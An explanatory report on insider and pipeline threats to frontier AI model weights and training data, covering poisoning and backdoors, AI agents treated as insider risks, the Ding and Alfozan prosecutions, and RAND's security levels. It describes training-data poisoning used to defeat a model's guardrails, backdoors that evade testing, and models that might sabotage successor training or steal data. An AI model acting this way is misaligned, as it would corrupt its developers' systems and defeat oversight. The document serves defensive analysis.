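# Insider and pipeline threats to AI model weights and training data

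## How a frontier model is built and where it can be attacked

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the best in existence when its developer finishes it. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train one by running a learning program on thousands of specialised chips, using very large amounts of text, code and images. The program adjusts a long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Further training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

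The pipeline is the chain of data, code, machines and people that turns raw data into a tested, deployed model. Many people and programs need authorised access to parts of it to do their work, and any person or program with that access is an insider. An insider could copy the weights, slip material into the training data, change a training job or falsify a test result. Outsiders can do some of this too, often by first gaining an insider's access.

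### Taking and changing

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply information security's long-standing distinction between confidentiality and integrity to AI. Confidentiality means that nobody takes the weights or other private material. Integrity means that nobody secretly changes the weights, the training data or the systems that train and serve the model. It also covers test scores, because developers rely on them when deciding whether to release a model. The third standard security goal is availability, which means that the system runs when people need it. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives mostly protect availability, since a developer immediately loses revenue during an outage.

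A confidentiality failure is hard to undo. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day was permanently leaked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would carry the same risks as weights that a developer publishes deliberately, possibly without any of the mitigations. After an integrity failure, the developer still has its model and continues to use it.

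### From raw data to a running service

Building a model starts with data collection. Developers scrape much of the data from the public web and buy more from commercial aggregators, so a thief gains relatively little at this stage, and tampering is the greater concern. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, starts from the premise that models learn their decision logic from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Anyone who publishes on the web has some access at this stage. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Outsiders cannot know, however, whether their material will pass the developer's filters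 or end up in the training set at all. An insider who can read the filtering code can tell what will pass, and one who can edit the code could weaken the filters.

Meanwhile, researchers write the training code, which fixes the model's architecture (its structure before training begins) and the learning procedure. Many staff need to see this code, including those looking for improvements and those making the model run faster. RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, which makes it harder to protect than the weights. Someone who stole only the method would still need the data and computing power to train a model. RAND (2026) has since extended its work on weights to these algorithmic secrets. Someone who tampers with the code could plant bugs or inefficiencies that slow the developer down. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their analysis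 but call them quite plausible.

Pretraining is the long first training run over the main body of data. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The staff who launch and monitor the run have access to it, as do the programs that restart it after a fault. Employees of the cloud company that owns the machines may also have access. A thief who copied the weights partway through would get an unfinished model on which the developer had already spent much of the training budget. Tampering with the run could waste it or change what the model learns.

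The next stage is fine-tuning, which consists of shorter rounds of training on smaller, mostly private collections of worked examples and human ratings, some of which contractors supply. Someone who stole this data would learn how the developer shapes its model's behaviour. Changing that behaviour generally requires inside access, but Banerjee and Aarne note that outsiders can try to game users' "thumbs up" ratings if the developer trains on them. They also think it likely that developers vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data, because developers expect trouble from web data. If this conjecture is right, insiders have the most precise influence over the model at a stage where the data is checked less carefully. AI models now help to produce this material too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists synthetic data, training environments, training code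 and AI graders among the things a rogue employee or a rogue model could corrupt.

Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The finished checkpoint is the most valuable target in the pipeline, and anyone who can read the storage can in principle copy it. Someone who can write to the storage could replace the legitimate file with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. Cruder damage is quick to detect, because weights set to zero can be found by inspection and random noise sharply increases the model's error on held-out data, a measurement developers routinely record with each checkpoint.

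The next stage is evaluation. An evaluation harness gives the model test tasks, runs its answers and records the scores. Test engineers and sometimes outside evaluators have access to the harness. The model under test also has access in a sense, because the harness often runs code that the model has written. A thief could take the test questions, which lose much of their value once someone trains a model on them. Tampering could change a failing score to a passing one and so lead to the use of a faulty or dangerous model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company isolated its training and test environments more strictly after its July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

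At deployment, engineers copy the weights onto the machines that answer users' requests. This gives operations staff, cloud engineers and data-centre technicians potential access to the weights, which are as valuable to a thief here as in checkpoint storage. An attacker could also replace the weights or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany users' messages. Changes to the weights are easier to detect at this stage because the weights are no longer being updated. The developer can compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) for each serving copy and compare it with the hash of the approved version.

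### A file that many machines must read

The most valuable asset in this pipeline, the model's weights, has to be online, a requirement with no close match in ordinary software. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as "merely files" that must be decrypted and deployed before they are of any use. Serving machines need them to answer customers, and research machines need them to train the next model. OpenAI contrasts this with certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities and can keep their master keys permanently off the internet, and with cryptocurrency owners, who can hold coins in a disconnected "cold wallet".

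The file is also cheap to use once stolen. RAND put the cost of running a model such as GPT-4 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), compared with tens of millions of dollars to train one. A thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

RAND nonetheless considers weights easier to secure than either architecture or training data. Frontier models run to terabytes, so copying one without authorisation takes time and creates traffic that a defender can watch for. Most users need a model's answers rather than the file, so a developer can put a narrow interface between users and the weights. Confidential computing hardware may eventually help by keeping weights encrypted until they reach the chip that uses them. OpenAI called that technology nascent in 2024. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues,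 2026), a panel of industry and government experts ranked it fourth in importance among steps the field should still take.

### Numbers that nobody can read

The other feature concerns integrity. Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, so a reviewer can read a changed line and automatic tools can flag it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody can identify which ones a poisoned example altered. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), no one can check weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. Developers do keep earlier checkpoints, but restoring one helps only if they know when the tampering began.

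The usual alternatives to reading the weights directly are also weak. The weights change at every training step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Auditors cannot simply repeat the run and look for differences, because training is not deterministic and two untampered runs on the same data can produce different weights. Banerjee and Aarne discuss recording the weights, data and random seeds at every step, but concede that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks.

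Testing the finished model can miss a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, because the testers do not know the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think methods that examine the model's internals can often find backdoors that questioning the model misses. Inspecting the training data is not reliable either. They cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

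For these reasons, an integrity failure can go unnoticed for longer than a theft. This is an inference from how the systems work, and nobody has published figures that would settle it. Thefts can stay hidden too. RAND observes that most intrusions by the most capable attackers, especially states, go undiscovered for years. But a thief has to get the copy out over a network or through a door, both of which a defender can watch, while tampering doesn't require sending anything out.

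### Kinds of insider

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies. They disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The standard US definition of an insider, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) page *Defining Insider Threats*, is any person who has or had authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff.

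The malicious insider acts for gain or out of a grievance, sometimes with a partner outside. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security rules and pass off unusual access as a business need, and about junior engineers, who handle the training pipeline directly and attract less attention. The careless insider knows the rules and ignores them, or makes a mistake. CISA's examples include misplacing a storage device and sending a sensitive document to the wrong address. The coerced insider acts under pressure, and may have a spotless record and no wish to do harm. RAND lists extortion as a route to the weights, along with bribery and the planting of job candidates.

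The access system treats an outsider who logs in with stolen credentials as the employee they belong to, and the employee may not know. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. Controls that limit what an account can do are therefore more useful than controls that assess the person behind it, such as background checks, which do not stop an impersonator.

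Developers now give AI agents permission to write code, launch experiments and read internal systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that such an agent meets the existing definition of an insider risk, which requires authorised access and harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". On their reading, the definition applies without anyone having to settle whether the agent has intentions. Most official programmes still use the terms "a person" or "personnel", and SecureWorld reports that CISA's 2026 update to its insider guide covers AI that deceives employees but does not cover agents as insiders.

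Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI agents "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. That seems too strong, because a company can confine an agent and record everything it does, which it could not do to its staff. Much of their evidence also comes from adversarial test settings, and they accept that models may behave differently in real use. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the ability to sabotage the training of a successor. By August 2026, OpenAI still required automatic monitoring of tool-using training runs and evaluations of its stronger models, to look for unauthorised access and data theft by the models themselves.

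### The ordinary controls

Software companies have used a fairly standard set of measures against most of these insiders for decades. One is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access that the current task requires. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service, AccessManager, whose grants of access to sensitive resources expire after a set period unless renewed. Another is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. In 2024, OpenAI required approval from more than one party before a researcher could reach the storage that held model weights or an engineer could merge infrastructure code into the version that goes live.

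Logging means recording who did what and when, ideally somewhere those people cannot edit. It does not stop an attack by itself, but it lets investigators reconstruct events. Sandboxing means running code in a closed environment where it can reach only the files and networks it needs. Dependency pinning fixes the exact version of every outside software package, so that a supplier's altered release is not installed automatically. It does not help if the pinned version was already compromised.

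Signing attaches a cryptographic mark that shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. The NSA guidance recommends it for training data, with each revision signed by the person who made it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies abroad, notes that such checks only compare data with its source, so they miss any change made before publication. A provenance record, a verifiable account of the inputs and steps that produced a file, is meant to make those earlier changes detectable.

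An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network in a given time, while an allowlist restricts where data may go. OpenAI's research environment in 2024 used an allowlist, blocking outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. All these measures slow researchers down. OpenAI wrote in the post describing this environment that exceptions were sometimes vital to its research, but that other controls had to make up for them.

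## Two prosecuted insiders: Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

US prosecutors have brought criminal cases against engineers at two frontier developers. A jury found that Linwei Ding stole trade secrets about the computers on which Google trains its models. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding a recorder in a room where OpenAI's executives met. The cases concern documents and conversations rather than stolen weights, and some of the defences that rely on the large size of weight files do little to protect either.

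### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding, also known as Leon, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Part of his job was clustering, which means linking thousands of chips to train a model too large for any one of them. The job gave him access to internal documents on how Google designs and configures these systems.

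Ding took more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. He also copied much that prosecutors did not call secret. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

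Ding copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The Wire China, a magazine that covered the trial, reports that he uploaded 129 files on the first day, 21 May 2022, and nearly 600 documents within three months.

Ding was looking for work in China at the time. In June 2022, a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In November 2023, while still a Google employee, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a startup incubator that had just agreed to take a 7 percent stake in the company. In one slide, he proposed to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for Chinese conditions.

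### The checks that missed him

Google had software on its machines to detect confidential material leaving the company. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this software relied on contextual information, such as identifiers for a document's authors and the folder it came from. Ding copied the material in a way that did not preserve this information, so the software could not use it to detect his copies.

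Ding's copying was also hard to spot among the roughly six million uploads and downloads that Google's systems record from company devices each day. At that rate, if each document counted as one upload, his copying made up fewer than one in a million of the events over those eleven months.

In early December 2023 Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some held information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed him by video on 8 December at nine in the morning, California time. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding denied that he had another job or was looking for one. He signed an affidavit that he had deleted any confidential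 documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case. Later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer.

Google's building records showed him in California all this time because, before leaving, he had given his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it now and then. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, citing the indictment, reports scans on 4, 6 and 8 December, the last on the day of the interview. His laptop's internet address pointed to China, but nobody at Google compared the two records. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after the company began requiring office attendance, so a false scan probably would not have stood out.

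Ding resigned on 26 December. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that Google learned three days later that he had appeared in Beijing as the head of a company. The information came from an outside source that has never become public. Security staff suspended his network access within an hour and checked the logs from his laptop. They found hundreds of uploads, the first recorded more than a year and a half earlier, and many had file names that matched internal code names for Google's most advanced chips.

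The next morning, Ding entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from his work laptop before Google locked it remotely. The logs recorded the deletion. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### Fourteen convictions, then seven

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government.

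Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had taken personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after the upload. A defence expert said it was very implausible that someone could rebuild all or part of Google's system from the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. In January 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours.

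Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). At a hearing in June, he had said that Ding's dealings in the autumn of 2023 could hardly prove what Ding intended when he uploaded the files that spring. Chhabria found only that Ding had by late 2023 developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

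On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on whether the fine was $2,500 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) or $25,000 (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

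The State Department also sanctioned the businesses around Ding on 19 October, naming Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the sanctions bar Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions law covers significant theft of trade secrets, so the government did not need the espionage counts that Chhabria had thrown out. China's commerce ministry objected that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus is an odd target in one respect, because prosecutors had argued at trial that Ding deceived it too, by setting up an email account in the name of a Google vice president and offering him as a reference.

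### The recorder at OpenAI

The case against Alfozan is at a much earlier stage. The details below are allegations from a criminal complaint, and he is presumed innocent.

OpenAI had employed Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, as an engineer since July 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI personnel found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September. Its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's relations with government.

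The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which, according to the FBI, filmed him entering and checking behind the television. According to the complaint, he also repeatedly queried a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Before his arrest, he allegedly left a bag unattended in another room with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder inside.

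Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, not with trade-secret theft or espionage. The complaint does not detail what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

Google's investigator asked Ding about a lead and accepted a signed promise, whereas OpenAI collected more evidence and brought in the FBI. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because a recorder hidden behind a television is much harder to explain innocently than files uploaded to a personal account. But Google could have searched the logs of Ding's earlier uploads before it closed the case. It found the rest of the uploads when it searched those logs three weeks later.

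### Know-how has no single location

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) covers algorithmic secrets, which can leak through a document or a conversation. It defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Such an insight may be a better architecture, a way of cleaning data, a fine-tuning method or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run.

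The same insight can exist in code, in an internal document, in slides shown to executives and in several people's memories, so locking down one copy leaves the others exposed. A new training trick may take only a few sentences to explain. The RAND researchers found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They note that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

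Such a leak can matter as much as the loss of a model. Stolen weights give the thief one working system immediately, but a thief who can train models can use a stolen method to improve every later one. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

Ding's documents only partly fit this description. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude computing hardware from their definition, so the chip designs fall outside it, while some of the software for running large clusters probably falls inside. But all of it resembled an insight in the ways that matter to a defender. It was text and diagrams, many engineers had reason to read it, and it was of little use without a lot of money and skill. Rongshu and Ding had trouble raising that money. One Chinese venture firm turned them down in April 2023 because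 it wanted more detail on how they would carry out their plan.

The report lists 44 attack vectors, or ways in which someone might obtain an insight without authorisation, in nine categories that run from software flaws to bribery and break-ins. Most come from the 2024 work on weights. Six are new, including the risk from former employees, conversations designed to draw information out of staff, reading over someone's shoulder, and surveillance inside the building. The recorder at OpenAI would fit under surveillance. A hidden microphone is at most one step towards stealing weights, but in a room where executives discuss research it may be enough on its own to obtain an insight.

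These 44 vectors are a list of plausible routes, not a count of observed attacks. For the report, 20 experts judged which attacks were feasible for which kinds of attacker. Ten of them attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts worried most about employees who give away information in casual conversation, at conferences or to a skilled questioner. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

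The researchers then set out five insight security levels. Each level is designed for a stronger class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it. Levels 1 and 2 are basic security practice against amateurs and opportunistic professionals. To stop criminal groups and insiders, Level 3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and checks on suppliers. Levels 4 and 5 are for state attackers and would change how a company works, with isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The higher levels all rely on compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have the complete picture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights deserve which level.

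### What would have helped

Tighter access limits would have reduced how much Ding took but not stopped him. Google restricted some material and, according to its logs, refused him access to certain documents on 28 December 2023. But he worked on TPUs, GPUs and clustering, so he had a legitimate reason to read much of what he took. Compartmentalisation might have kept him from some of the seven categories of secret. Two-party authorisation suits rare and sensitive actions such as copying a checkpoint, but it is impractical for reading documentation, which engineers do all day.

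Google could have made better use of data-loss detection. Software that examined the content of files would not have needed the missing labels. Even searching file names for the code names of unreleased chips would have flagged many of the uploads. Counting each person's uploads might also have worked, since few employees can have a good reason to send nearly 600 documents to a personal account in three months. The simplest measure would have been an allowlist that blocked all uploads from work laptops to personal accounts.

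An egress limit would have made no difference, because 1,255 PDF files would fit on a memory stick and fall below any practical limit. None of these controls prevents someone from photographing a screen or remembering what is on it. They also do not apply to Alfozan's alleged method, in which no file crossed the company's network.

In both cases physical security produced useful evidence but did not prevent the act. Google's badge readers recorded that a card had entered the building, but not who was carrying it. Automatically comparing the badge records with the laptop's location would have exposed the trick on the first day. At OpenAI, a rule kept Alfozan out of executive meetings, but according to the complaint it did not keep him out of the meeting room when it was empty. A lock that admitted only listed people would have been an obvious safeguard, as would regular searches for devices.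 OpenAI may already carry out such searches, since someone found the recorder within about two days. ABC News does not explain why anyone looked behind the television, so it is unclear whether the recorder was found through a procedure or by luck.

### The insiders nobody caught

If the allegations against Alfozan are true, both men were easy to catch in the end. Ding advertised Google's technology from a stage and let the incubator publish his biography. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, about 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and the day an outsider exposed him. Someone who copied the same files in the same way and then quietly joined a competitor would have given Google much less reason to check the logs.

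Two detected cases cannot show how common such insiders are, because nobody knows how many others tried, how many succeeded or how many employers dismissed someone without calling the FBI. The cases do show that a low number of prosecutions is weak evidence of a low number of thefts. They also reveal little about who the typical insider is, because prosecutors choose their cases. The Wire China notes that the US government had made Chinese economic espionage a priority for years, including through a programme that ended in 2022 after a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. A company that watched its foreign staff more closely because of these two cases would be relying on a sample shaped by prosecutors' priorities.

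### Monitoring and dissent

Stricter insider programmes can also silence whistleblowers. An employee who believes a developer has hidden a failed safety test may copy internal documents to a personal account to show them to a regulator. To detection software, this looks the same as what Ding did. If staff know that the company records every upload, message and badge scan, some will decide that raising a concern is not worth the risk. Compartmentalisation makes the problem worse because fewer people see enough to realise that something is wrong. The security team that reads the logs also has a conflict of interest, because it answers to the managers the employee may be complaining about.

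Defenders of such programmes can reply that a company can protect its secrets without monitoring everything. Checks for bulk transfers of chip documentation would have caught Ding, and people reporting misconduct seldom need anything close to the 14,000 pages in his case. A developer can also give staff a way to pass evidence to an independent body without taking copies home, forbid the security team to search for critics, and have someone outside the management chain check how the team uses its logs. Each of these measures costs little compared with the rest of a security programme.

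This reply works well for the measures up to RAND's level 3. It is weaker at levels 4 and 5, where the defence includes limits on whom researchers may talk to, so the rules would have to provide for an outside channel from the start. The Ding case gives a practical reason to include one. Google's software and its investigator both missed him, and the company acted because somebody came forward. His intern had known about the badge for weeks. If staff are afraid to approach the security team, it will hear less about thefts like Ding's as well as about management's failures.

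## Security levels for model weights and how far developers meet them

In 2024, RAND drew up a scale of five security levels for model weights, from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5. It defines each level by the attacker that a system at that level should stop. Developers and their critics use the scale when they argue about how well a company protects its models. RAND later adapted it for algorithmic secrets.

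### How RAND built the scale

RAND first sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. It then grouped 38 attack vectors for stealing weights into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen passwords. The other five cover AI-specific attacks, eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence such as bribery.

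The report lists most vectors because there is a known case of each working in the real world, though not necessarily at an AI company. It also includes some newer attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts vouched for but could not document publicly. It omits data poisoning because it covers only theft.

Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score reflects the chance that one operation by the most capable attacker in the class would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. A 5 therefore does not mean that such an attacker could probably steal a frontier model from a well-defended developer.

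The scores are expert judgements. RAND collected estimates, showed the experts tentative scores, revised the scores and held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. Each published score is a rough "center of mass" of their views. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed much more about break-ins, attacks through suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. The scale is therefore better supported at its lower levels than at its upper levels, which call for the most expensive measures. RAND also warns that it may have underestimated states, because most of their operations never become public.

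RAND used the scores to place each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the vector it counters, then adjusted the placements with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
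|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central weight storage, restricted interfaces, multi-party authorisation |
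| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight, so that one failure does not expose the weights. RAND says the lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen from a forgotten second copy.

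### What the levels require against insiders

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that meets SL2 could stop most opportunistic hackers, but one of its own engineers could still steal the weights.

At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in centrally managed storage on dedicated machines and reduces the number of people with access to them. Those who still need access use the model through a narrow software interface that makes the weights hard to copy. The interface's code should be short and well tested, and should use as little outside software as possible. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also runs an insider-threat programme, tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, and hires testers to act as malicious employees. Most of these measures work equally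 well against an outsider who has an employee's password.

The experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces make the number matter less, because an engineer who can query a model but cannot read its weights file is a much smaller risk. This argument is right for theft but less convincing for tampering, since someone with permission to fine-tune a model through an approved interface can still change how it behaves.

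The higher levels are more intrusive. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors, and SL5 requires supervising everyone who enters the area where the weights are.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's security commitments are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It has published several versions of them, so outsiders can follow how they changed. The relevant standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is not the same as RAND's SL3.

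In the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic said that ASL-3 should protect weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A revised footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) changelog.

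The ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a misleading term because the definition depends on access, not skill. It includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The only insiders the standard covers are "basic" ones, who have no such access and cannot request it. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception, so a developer can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

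Anthropic made this change, which it called minor, in the same month that it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A critic could reasonably say that the company weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. In Anthropic's defence, a narrow promise that a company keeps is more useful to outsiders than a broad one that it cannot keep. The exclusion also doesn't mean that Anthropic takes no precautions against these employees.

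In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls on weights. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access, privileged users must log in again every hour, and only company-managed devices can reach systems holding the weights. Anthropic still excluded some insiders and advanced state attackers from the threats it claims to protect against, saying that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had excluded targeted state attacks, saying that its model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. Unlike that earlier reason, the new one will still apply as models become more dangerous.

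The exclusions remained in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic said no frontier developer, including itself, met the higher standard.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and separated what it promises from what it recommends to the industry. Under the original version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In the July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Once a model can automate research, it also recommends controls that would restrain every insider, up to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers,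 including the employees excluded from the standard Anthropic itself has promised to meet.

Anthropic does not promise more because, it argues, a developer that stopped alone to build such defences would fall behind less careful rivals. Some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do. For example, if it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it either has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. The commitments are also meant to ensure that it follows its own recommendations when it is confident that other developers are following them. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that almost no meaningful commitments about releases remain, because Anthropic decides for itself which arguments are good.

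Anthropic serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Its 2025 policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this must include teams at those three companies. If the companies' staff count as outsiders, Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from people whose employers own the machines that hold them.כounting the staff as insiders with access would mean that the policy's exclusion of such insiders covers many people whom Anthropic does not employ.

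### What other developers promise

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. RAND defines SL3 as the first level that covers insiders and SL4 as the first that covers most state operations. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind added the caveat that one company's security is worth much less if others do not match it.

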